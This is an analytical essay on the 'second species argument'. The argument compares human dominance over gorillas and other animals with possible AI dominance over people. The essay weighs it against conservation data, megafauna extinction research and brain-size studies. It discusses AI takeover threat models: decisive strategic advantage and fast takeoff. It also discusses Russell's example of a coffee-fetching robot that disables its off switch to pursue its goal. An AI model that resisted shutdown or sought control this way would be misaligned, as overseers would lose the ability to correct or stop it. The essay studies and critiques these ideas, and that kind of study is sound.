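# Human dominance over other animals as a guide to what more intelligent machines could do

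## The argument from human dominance to machine dominance

The second species argument concerns the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents start from the power humans have over other animals, such as gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. They attribute this power to the human brain and infer that if machines came to have better minds than people, the fate of humanity could depend on the machines. Humanity would then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, hence the name. Versions of the argument go back at least to 1863.

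*Dominance* here means that one group's choices determine what happens to another group, and not the reverse. The dominant group need not be hostile, or even paying attention. *General intelligence* means the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. A chess program, which is skilled at only one task, lacks it. It is hard to tell whether general intelligence explains human dominance, because people have other advantages over gorillas, including knowledge inherited from earlier generations, cooperation on a huge scale, greater numbers, and perhaps good luck. Human dominance is a serious precedent for machine dominance if machines would surpass people in whatever produced it, but much weaker evidence if they would surpass people only in something else.

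### Early versions

The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the pseudonym Cellarius in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* in June 1863. He asked what creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were building it. Machines, he wrote, were acquiring a self-regulating power that would be to them what intellect had been to humans. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and the machines would treat him kindly because they would need him to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler nevertheless ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. He later worked this material into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

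Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, returned to the idea in two talks in 1951. *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, mentions the possibility that "we might be superseded by the pig or the rat". The remark comes in a passage on why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Hardly anyone disputes that pigs could in theory overtake humans, but nobody worries about it, because people have lived with pigs for so long without the pigs growing much cleverer. Turing thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He took it for granted that a species' standing rests on its intelligence, and did not argue from how people treat pigs. He thought people would feel humbled even if they could still switch the machines off.

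He went further in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after machine thinking had started, and to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He noted that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These advantages would help machines keep and pool what they had learned, and have little to do with how clever a single machine is.

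These early versions gave no reason to expect a large gap in intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the paper's abstract, he wrote that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early.

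### The modern statements

The argument took most of its present shape in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short piece by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that answered the online forum Edge's question "What will change everything?" Bostrom argued that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to any special strength or sharp teeth. He used intelligence in a broad sense that included creativity, social intuition and wisdom. Brains made complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances possible, and brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Machines could lift that limit. Bostrom estimated that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, and he thought better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more. Machines are also easy to copy, and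 each copy could start with everything its predecessors knew. He called the possible result *superintelligence*, a general intelligence far better than the best human minds at every kind of thinking that matters.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compared gorillas' dependence on humans with humans' dependence on a future superintelligence. He also pointed out that people have the advantage of moving first, because they will choose the machines' initial conditions, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans.

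Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the worry its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside substantially more intelligent machines. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) argues that because intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species, and people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, they face the problem of retaining power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. Russell proposes to solve it with machines that remain uncertain about what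 people want and therefore defer to them.

The name "second species argument" comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defended four claims, and held that without a concerted effort at prevention there is a significant chance that all of them come true:

- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
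- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- The goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
- The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo uses the comparison with animals to motivate this list, but none of its claims mention animals. He credits human control of the world to the ability to coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and he expects AIs to become better than people at the tasks that maintain this control. Someone could reject the gorilla comparison and still accept all four claims on other grounds.

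In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues from one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, to the conclusion "That's scary". He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a thought easy to grasp. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

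Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. The first chapter of their book, "Humanity's Special Power", covers what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart anything can get, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*. That order makes sense, because the inference from human dominance over gorillas to machine dominance over people depends on each point in turn.

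### The premises

These statements leave steps out, as short statements do. A wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, spells several of them out ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). With a slightly finer division the argument looks like this:

1. Humans dominate other animals.
2. Superior human cognition is the reason.
3. Machines can come to exceed humans in the same respect.
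4. The excess would be large enough to produce dominance.
5. The machines would act on it.

Hardly anyone denies that humans dominate other animals. The history of humans and gorillas is a test of how far that dominance goes and when it began. The date matters because a long delay between the evolution of large brains and human dominance would suggest that large brains were not enough on their own.

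Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which is a causal claim. Even in Bostrom's account, brains produced human dominance indirectly, through social organisation and accumulated knowledge. Anthropologists call learning by watching, copying or being taught *social learning*, and they use *cumulative culture* for knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves, until no individual could have invented it alone. One objection that AI Impacts lists is that human dominance plausibly comes from this kind of culture and not from the cognitive abilities of individuals.

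Both views can be right if "the reason" is read loosely. Human brains may have been necessary for cumulative culture even if one clever brain could not achieve much alone. But the implications for machines depend heavily on which reading is used. If individual cleverness was enough, a single very clever machine has the same advantage on its own. If the brain mattered because it let millions of people pool what they knew, a machine's advantage depends on whether it can take over that pool, add to it and share the additions.

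Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this builds their conclusion into the premise, since an economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection applies especially to premise 2. If intelligence is success at steering the world, then humans are the most intelligent animals by definition, which doesn't explain why they steer it more than other animals do. Russell's definitions come close to the same problem. He defines a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives, and power as the ability to get what one wants regardless of what others want or do. In the comments under Ngo's report, a reader with a similar concern wanted a definition that left open whether being smart leads to good outcomes. Ngo agreed that a definition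 based on cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful. Premise 2 is worth testing only under a definition of that kind.

The phrase "in the same respect" matters in premise 3 because a machine can surpass humans at some tasks without dominating them. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than every human at arithmetic and dominates nobody. Russell rejects any single scale of intelligence for machines. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so he concludes that AI will not overtake human intelligence at any one moment. Ngo's wording handles this best because it refers to the tasks by which people maintain control and does not require an overall score. Current AI systems test the premise directly, since we can check which of the human advantages they already have. The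 evolution of humans from apes bears on it less directly, as evidence of how hard the ability was to produce the first time.

How much more intelligent than humans a machine would have to be to dominate them depends on what it is compared with. Bostrom's 2009 definition compares it with the best individual human brains. Russell's general-purpose AI has to perform well wherever humans "or collections of humans" can. That is a much higher bar, and probably the right one, since a machine seeking control would face governments, armies and companies. In some kinds of task, there may also be little room to improve on human ability. Chess is a useful test of this because machines passed the best humans long ago and the size of the gap is on record.

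Premise 5 is about motives. Russell thinks a machine needs neither consciousness nor spontaneous ambition to be dangerous. It is enough that people give a highly competent machine a fixed objective and specify it badly. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as a superintelligent agent would. Both arguments assume a machine that pursues goals over time. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies this as a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. The premise is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that merely answers questions honestly, without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. Among the historical cases, humans' treatment of gorillas comes closest to evidence on motives,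 though human motives are a doubtful guide to a machine's.

### Weak and strong conclusions, and speed

The weak conclusion, which Bostrom stated in nearly the same words in 2014, is that a machine more capable than humans could become very powerful. It requires only that cognition can be a source of power and that machines can have more of it than humans do. It doesn't address what machines would do with that power.

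According to the strong conclusion, such a machine would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. This changes "could" to "would" and replaces a dominant species with a single holder. The human precedent supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because no person, tribe or state has ever had complete control of the world. Humans came to dominate gorillas while competing with one another throughout. If the analogy supports any prediction here, it is that many machines would together be more powerful than people, with none in charge of the rest. Ngo's last claim, that AIs would gain control of humanity's future, fits that outcome as well as it fits a single ruler.

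To get from a dominant class of machines to one dominant machine, a proponent has to show that the leader would outpace the other machines and the people using them. Proponents usually support this with Good's explosion, which introduces claims about the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2009 Bostrom described a scenario in which takeoff takes weeks or hours, but he also wrote that the transition would be pivotal whether it was abrupt and singular or gradual, with many systems sharing the lead. The weak conclusion therefore doesn't depend on speed, since a machine that takes fifty years to surpass people has still surpassed them. Speed matters a great deal to the strong conclusion, because a fast takeoff gives rivals no time to catch up.

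The speed of a takeoff also affects what people could do about it. In a passage that the Cato Institute review quotes, Russell warns that if an intelligence explosion came before people had learned to control even slightly superhuman machines, they would have no time to learn. Writers disagree about whether human evolution makes a fast takeoff more likely, but a slow takeoff would not by itself solve the gorilla problem.

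### What one example can support

Only one lineage of apes has come to dominate other animals, and a single case supports some inferences much better than others.

Human dominance over other animals is good evidence that greater intelligence can lead to dominance. Humans descend from an ape without unusual strength or natural weapons, and their choices now determine what happens to the other apes. Anyone who thinks that differences between minds can never matter that much has to explain why this case is not a counterexample. But strictly, the example shows only that dominance is possible for creatures that have hands, language, long childhoods and large cooperative groups as well as human brains.

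Human dominance shows that one species can dominate others, but it supports a forecast about machines only if we know what caused it and machines would share that cause. Suppose a gardener fertilises one plot, which also gets more sun than the others, and it does well. She now knows that a plot can do that well. To predict how the next plot will do, she has to know whether the fertiliser or the sun was responsible, and whether the next plot will get it.

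The fact that humans dominate other animals does not show why they do. If individual intelligence produced this dominance, we would expect humans to dominate gorillas, and we would expect it about equally if cumulative culture did. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observation should shift the odds between two hypotheses, is therefore close to 1, however vividly the gorilla example is described.

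Cases where the candidate causes vary separately can change the odds, and most of the cases that bear on premise 2 are of this kind. Other animal species differ in intelligence but have little cumulative culture, so if intelligence alone brings dominance, the more intelligent species should tend to dominate the less intelligent. Young children and apes can take the same tests, which gives some idea of what the human advantage consists of before schooling has added much to it. European explorers lost in unfamiliar country were as intelligent as before but lacked local knowledge. The people of Tasmania, cut off from the mainland, had human brains but only a small community in which to preserve their knowledge. Neanderthals had brains as large as those of the humans who replaced them. In the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, small forces overthrew empires whose people were just as intelligent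 as the invaders.

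## Gorillas and humans: what human dominance is and when it began

Gorillas live wild only in equatorial Africa, and biologists recognise four subspecies. Nearly all gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which number about 361,000 according to the United Nations convention on migratory species. *Gorilla gorilla, Western Gorilla* (Maisels, Bergl and Williamson, 2016), an assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List of extinction risk, puts the Cross River gorilla of Nigeria and Cameroon at 250 to 300. Fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The last full count of mountain gorillas, from censuses in 2015 and 2018, was 1,063. A Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla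 population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) said that preliminary results of a new census show an increase.

| Subspecies | Where it lives | Estimated number | Red List status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland | Gabon, Cameroon, Congo and neighbouring countries | about 361,000 | Critically Endangered |
| Cross River | Nigeria, Cameroon | 250–300 | Critically Endangered |
| Grauer's | eastern Democratic Republic of Congo | fewer than 7,000 | Critically Endangered |
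| Mountain | Uganda, Rwanda, Democratic Republic of Congo | 1,063, probably more now | Endangered |

That makes about 370,000 gorillas and more than eight billion people, or over 20,000 people for every gorilla.

Most of the gorilla figures come from counting nests, because the animals are hard to see in dense forest and each one builds a nest to sleep in every night. For Grauer's gorilla, *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* estimated how the rate of finding nests relates to gorilla density at nine sites, then applied that relation across the animal's range. Such estimates can change a lot. In 2016, IUCN's *Four out of six great apes one step away from extinction* reported a fall from 16,900 Grauer's gorillas in 1994 to 3,800 in 2015, a loss of 77%. The current figure is higher because of newer surveys, not because the population recovered. Senckenberg still puts the loss at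 roughly 60% over about 20 years.

Western lowland gorillas are fairly numerous, but their population fell by 18.75% between 2005 and 2013, or about 2.56% a year. They count as Critically Endangered because, if that rate continues, more than 80% of them will be gone in three gorilla generations, or 66 years.

### Mammals by weight

Biomass, the total weight of living things, is a broader measure of human dominance than a comparison with gorillas. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated in *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* that humans make up 36% of the biomass of all mammals, livestock 60%, and wild mammals, including whales, 4%. They also estimated that the total weight of wild land mammals is about a seventh of what it was before the great extinctions of large animals.

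Lior Greenspoon and colleagues revised the wild figure in *The Global Biomass of Wild Mammals* (2023) by extrapolating from species with population counts to the many without. They estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild marine mammals about 40 million, compared with 390 million for people and 630 million for livestock. That puts the wild share of total mammal weight nearer 6% than 4%. Wild land mammals weigh about as much as pet and stray dogs. The uncertainty is large (13 to 38 million tonnes for wild land mammals), but even the top of that range is about a tenth of the weight of humanity.

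Most of this imbalance is recent. *The Global Biomass of Mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined.

Biomass is a good measure of how much of the world's land and food goes to people and the animals they keep, but not of who is in charge, since cattle outweigh humans and control nothing.

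### How gorillas lose ground

Hunting does the most damage to western gorillas, although it is illegal in every country where they live. Maisels and colleagues trace much of the problem to roads. Until the mid-1990s, a large part of the western lowland gorilla's range was roadless forest with very few people and many gorillas. Governments have since allocated almost all the unprotected dry-land forest to logging companies. The companies' roads let hunters in and let traders carry the meat to towns where it sells for a high price. Gorillas are now scarcest near roads, except where forest guards run checkpoints. About 58% of western lowland gorillas live outside both protected areas and certified logging concessions.

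Much of the killing is incidental. Hunters in the Cross River gorilla's range don't generally seem to seek out gorillas, but they shoot at least one to three a year when they come across them, which matters in a population of 300. Their snares for other animals can catch gorillas too. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorillas on the IUCN Red List of Threatened Species* reports that further east, thousands of Grauer's gorillas were killed to feed people who had invaded protected areas to mine illegally.

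People also take gorillas' land. *Gorilla Journal 72* (Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, 2026) describes people illegally clearing forest for farms and charcoal in the Itombwe reserve, where Grauer's gorillas live. Almost three quarters of the western lowland gorilla's range would suit oil palm, and growers are running out of room in Asia. Cross River gorillas already keep mostly to steep, remote ground, apparently because people use the lowlands and not because the hills have better food.

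Disease is a weaker example of human control over gorillas. The Ebola virus killed about 95% of the gorillas in the areas hit by the worst outbreaks, and between 1995 and 2000 about three quarters of the western lowland gorillas in six affected protected areas disappeared. No one chose these losses, and the forest was largely intact. Human choices do affect recovery, though. Maisels and colleagues cite an estimate that full recovery would take 75 to 131 years if poaching stopped, which they consider unlikely.

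### How mountain gorillas recovered

There were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas in the 1980s, and their numbers have since risen by more than 70%. They had seemed the gorilla subspecies most likely to go extinct, because their habitat covers only about 800 square kilometres and a dense human population surrounds it. Rangers guarded the parks, vets treated the animals, and the governments of the three countries where the gorillas live worked together. Communities near the parks get a share of what tourists pay to see gorillas, and Joward Baluku, a Ugandan official, told Xinhua that this has made people less likely to see the animals as a threat. In 2018 the IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from Critically Endangered to Endangered.

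Grauer's gorillas belong to the same species as mountain gorillas but declined steeply over much of the same period. A difference between the two animals seems unlikely to explain this. Grauer's gorillas lived amid war and illegal mining, but their numbers held roughly steady in some community-managed forests. Senckenberg warns that the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped.

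Human control now extends to individual animals. Re:wild's *Critically endangered gorilla orphaned as a baby gives birth after historic return* (2026) describes Lulingu, a Grauer's gorilla rescued from the illegal wildlife trade at 18 months and raised in a sanctuary. Conservationists later moved her and three other females to Virunga National Park to build up a small, isolated population, and she gave birth there in May 2026.

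Humans dominate gorillas in the sense defined earlier, because gorillas decline or recover according to what people do, and nothing gorillas do has a comparable effect on people. But no single person or group controls what happens to gorillas. Governments have banned killing them and have mostly failed to stop it.

### The extinction of large mammals

Western scientists first formally described the gorilla in 1847. By then, people had probably been driving other large animals to extinction for tens of thousands of years.

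About 50,000 years ago there were more than 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals weighing over 44 kilograms. At least 97 had vanished by 10,000 years ago, as Anthony Barnosky and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (2004). They included mammoths, ground sloths and rhinoceros-sized relatives of the wombat. Australia and the Americas each lost over 70% of their genera of large mammals, while Africa lost less than a quarter.

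This geography is one reason to suspect that people caused the extinctions. *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, where animals had a long time to adapt to human hunters as the hunters improved. In Australia and the Americas, skilled hunters arrived among animals that had never met any. But the climate was also changing sharply, and in North America the last ice age ended at about the time people spread across the continent, which makes the two possible causes hard to separate.

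Christopher Sandom and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Global Late Quaternary Megafauna Extinctions Linked to Humans, Not Climate Change* (2014). They mapped, country by country, the 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that died out, globally or on a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They then tested whether the losses were worst where the climate had changed most or where humans were newest. The losses closely followed the history of human settlement. They were at most weakly linked to climate change, and only in Eurasia.

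Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on finding fossils. A genome holds traces of how large the population was in the past, and Juraj Bergman and colleagues used these to reconstruct the history of 139 large species that are still alive. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene Population Declines in Extant Megafauna* (2023), they found that 91% of the species had declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, on every landmass, and the worldwide spread of *Homo sapiens* explained the pattern better than climate did.

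Islands offer the best test of whether people or the changing climate killed off large animals, because people reached many of them thousands of years after the ice age ended. Ground sloths disappeared from the American mainland roughly 11,000 radiocarbon years ago but survived in the Caribbean until about 4,400, as David Steadman and colleagues showed in *Asynchronous Extinction of Late Quaternary Sloths on Continents and Islands* (2005). The end of the ice age can't easily explain a gap of more than 6,000 years, but the gap fits the arrival of people, who reached the islands thousands of years after the mainland. People settled New Zealand around 1300, and its moa, giant flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries. In *Extinct New Zealand Megafauna Were Not in Decline before Human Colonization* (2014), Morten Allentoft and colleagues analysed DNA from 281 moa and found no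 sign of falling numbers in the preceding 4,000 years.

Most of the dissent is about particular continents. In *Climate Change, Not Human Population Growth, Correlates with Late Quaternary Megafauna Declines* (2021), Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt used radiocarbon dates from North America as a proxy for the numbers of people and large animals over time. They found that the animals declined when temperatures fell, with no lasting relationship to the number of people. In *Revisiting Paleoindian Exploitation of Extinct North American Mammals* (2015), Donald Grayson and David Meltzer reviewed the supposed kill sites and accepted evidence of hunting for only five of the 37 genera that the continent lost. Human footprints in New Mexico may be over 20,000 years old. If so, people and mammoths shared North America for some 10,000 years. For Australia, Stephen Wroe and colleagues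 argued in *Climate Change Frames Debate over the Extinction of Megafauna in Sahul* (2013) that most of the lost species had disappeared before people arrived.

These are serious objections to the idea that hunters swept through a continent and killed everything in a few centuries. They do less to weaken the claim that people were a main cause of the extinctions, because even light hunting can exterminate an animal that breeds slowly. John Alroy's *A Multispecies Overkill Simulation of the End-Pleistocene Megafaunal Mass Extinction* (2001) simulated the hunting of 41 North American species, assuming slow human population growth and hunters who took whatever they met. The model correctly predicted whether a species would survive for 32 of the 41. Hunting that light would leave few kill sites, and it need not closely follow the size of the human population, which is the relationship Stewart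 and his co-authors tested. *An Extremely Low-Density Human Population Exterminated New Zealand Moa*, by Richard Holdaway and colleagues (2014), estimated that New Zealand had no more than about one person per 100 square kilometres when the moa were exterminated.

People almost certainly caused the island extinctions and were probably a main cause of the continental ones, with climate contributing in North America and northern Eurasia. Of the large cases, Australia's is the least certain.

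### Farming and industry

The hunters who drove the moa to extinction probably had little idea that they were doing so, and they had no means of running a breeding programme. Humans gained more deliberate kinds of control over animals in later stages.

Farming began about 12,000 years ago. It let people decide which plants and animals would occupy a piece of land, and it let the human population grow from a few million to about a billion by 1800. People already lived on nearly three quarters of the world's land when farming began, according to a reconstruction of past land use by Erle Ellis and colleagues, *People Have Shaped Most of Terrestrial Nature for at Least 12,000 Years* (2021). Farmers replaced wild animals with their own. In *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* (2008), Barnosky estimated that the total weight of large animals, including humans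 and livestock, collapsed with the Quaternary extinctions and did not return to its earlier level until just before the Industrial Revolution.

After that it shot far above the old level, because fossil fuels gave people energy that no earlier ecosystem had contained. This last stage matters most for gorillas. People had lived in the forests of central Africa for thousands of years without coming close to eliminating gorillas, but Gabon lost over half of its gorillas between 1983 and 2000. Western gorillas went from Vulnerable on the Red List in 1986 to Endangered in 1996 and Critically Endangered by 2007. Humans therefore came to dominate different animals at very different times, tens of thousands of years ago for the mammoth or the giant ground sloth and within living memory for many gorillas.

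### Chapman's objection

David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, thinks that humans became powerful too late for innate intelligence to explain it. In his web-book *Better without AI*, which a reader quotes in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He argues that technologies that made people much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that better brains almost certainly played no part in the gains since the Industrial Revolution. Another participant in the discussion asks why, if humans are so inherently clever, they took over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow.

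Taken literally, the claim about chimpanzees is wrong, because chimpanzees hunt monkeys and other small animals. Chapman's "few thousand years" is also too short, by a factor of about ten. Early humans in what is now Germany were killing horses with wooden spears by 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. And if people were a main cause of the large-mammal extinctions, they were transforming whole continents by about 50,000 years ago, with no crops, cities or writing.

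Some researchers would date the start earlier still. In *Body Size Downgrading of Mammals over the Late Quaternary* (2018), Felisa Smith and colleagues found that extinctions were already hitting large species unusually hard by 125,000 years ago, and they blamed humans and their relatives. However, a loss of large animals isn't always a sign of human power. Africa's largest plant-eaters began to dwindle about 4.6 million years ago, long before anyone could have hunted them. In *Plio-Pleistocene Decline of African Megaherbivores* (2018), J. Tyler Faith and colleagues attributed this decline to spreading grassland.

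Correcting Chapman's date leaves much of his argument intact. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and its earliest members already had brains about as large as ours. If dominance began 50,000 years ago rather than 5,000, the delay shrinks from 295,000 years to 250,000, which is still most of the history of the species, so large brains did not bring dominance quickly. This is only moderate evidence for culture, because small populations, or changes in the brain that didn't affect its size, could also explain the delay. The industrial stage is better evidence, because human power over gorillas grew enormously in about 200 years, far too short a time for human brains to have evolved much.

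The extinctions suggest that dominance required much less inherited knowledge than an industrial society has. Small bands with spears, fire and a good knowledge of animals were apparently enough to eliminate mammoths. So it would be a mistake to conclude from Chapman's argument that a newcomer would need something like a civilisation of its own before it became dangerous.

### Whether dominance requires a wish to dominate

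A machine able to dominate people might have no interest in doing so. The psychologist Steven Pinker has accused writers on AI disaster of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence by itself no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Humans have such a drive because they descend from social primates, among whom high rank helped an animal survive and reproduce. Machines have no such ancestry, so they would lack the drive unless someone built it in.

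This may well be right about the drive to dominate, but gorillas have suffered very little from it. Logging companies, miners and farmers destroy gorilla habitat to get timber, ore and land. Hunters kill gorillas for meat to eat or sell, or catch them in snares set for other animals. If people lost all interest in status, the demand for timber and palm oil would remain, and so would most of the threat to gorillas.

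The other half of the reply is that a machine could come into conflict with people over resources in the same way. Russell answers Pinker and LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He accepts that a machine's intelligence doesn't fix its goals. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, won't make it refuse to go to certain addresses. But he argues that preserving itself and acquiring resources will arise anyway, as subgoals of any objective people give it. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he gives the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

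The gorilla example supports the point about resources much better than the point about off switches. Gorillas can't switch people off, so people have no need to disarm them. Humans could interfere with a machine, at least at first, which might give the machine a motive to act against them that people have never had towards gorillas. Humans would also be far better able to defend themselves than gorillas are.

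Russell's reply is also too strong in saying "any objective", as his own proposed remedy shows. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably has information the machine lacks. His argument applies only to machines that pursue a fixed objective thoroughly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system can tend to bring about some result in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat is a simple example, and humans are a more complicated one. A coffee robot of this kind might fetch the coffee reliably and never consider the off switch.

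The size of the goal matters too. Fetching one cup of coffee takes few resources, so a machine with that goal has little reason to compete with humans for them. Conflict over land or energy becomes likely only if the goal is open-ended, so that more resources always help, or if there are so many machines that their modest goals add up. Human demand for resources adds up in this second way. Few people who buy timber or palm oil want much of either, but the total demand from eight billion people is large.

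Finally, the reply assumes that the machine would care little about people for their own sake and have little use for them. Mountain gorillas recovered because a fairly small number of humans were fond of them and because tourists would pay to see them. Both motives were far weaker than the strongest human motives, but together they were enough to save about a thousand animals on 800 square kilometres.

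## Intelligence gaps between other animals

If intelligence alone brought dominance, the more intelligent of two species should usually dominate the other, even when neither is human. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doesn't find this pattern. Leopards and lions sometimes kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves. The post's writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no rule that smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem. On this view, human dominance is a single data point. AI Impacts similarly notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't clearly dominate them.

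The moth example is weak because elephants and moths want different things and rarely get in each other's way, so an elephant has nothing to gain by outwitting a moth. Leopards and chimpanzees do come into conflict, but the chimpanzee's greater intelligence doesn't reliably make up for the leopard's claws, stealth and night vision. Anyone can pick a pair of animals to suit either side, so studies of hundreds of species are a fairer test.

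### What large brains do for animals

These studies measure whether a species can establish itself somewhere new and whether it is likely to go extinct, rather than dominance itself. Both should be related to a species' power over its surroundings. Most of the studies use *relative brain size* as a stand-in for intelligence. This is how far a species' brain size is above or below what is normal for its body weight. The adjustment is needed because larger animals tend to have larger brains, which is the main reason a cow's brain is larger than a monkey's.

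People have released animals outside their native ranges many times, which amounts to a large, messy experiment. Sol, Duncan and colleagues studied more than 600 introductions of birds in *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment* (2005) and found that species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves.

*Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) repeated the test on about 440 introductions of 66 mammal species, 77% of which succeeded. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to succeed, even after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released, how fast the species bred and how many habitats it could use. Absolute brain size made no difference. The coefficient for relative brain size in the final model is 1.94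 (standard error 0.64). If the model's logarithms are to base ten, doubling the brain size of a typical species would raise its chance of success from 77% to roughly 86%. The number of animals released predicted success more reliably than relative brain size did.

Results for other animals are mixed. *Smart Moves* found the same advantage among reptiles and amphibians in six of seven regions of the world, but smaller-brained species did better in Australasia. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* describes an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species that found no effect of brain size. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that brain size did not predict which parrots now breed wild in the continental United States, and that the only predictor was how long ago each species had arrived.

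Breeding fast may matter at least as much as thinking well. Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, studied 149 introduced mammal species and found that those with larger litters were more likely to establish themselves and, later, to spread widely. Sol's group had found no effect of fertility. Capellini's group didn't test brain size, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier finding about it, but it suggests that large brains come with a disadvantage, because large-brained mammals tend to have small litters.

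That disadvantage shows up in extinction risk. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 mammal species using path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effects from those that work through other traits. Relative brain size had no detectable direct effect on a species' Red List status. But large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both are associated with a higher risk of extinction. The method can't prove causation, but a causal link is plausible, since even light hunting can wipe out a slow-breeding species. Among the 94 primates in the sample, large brains were also directly associated with higher risk, in addition to the risk from slow breeding.

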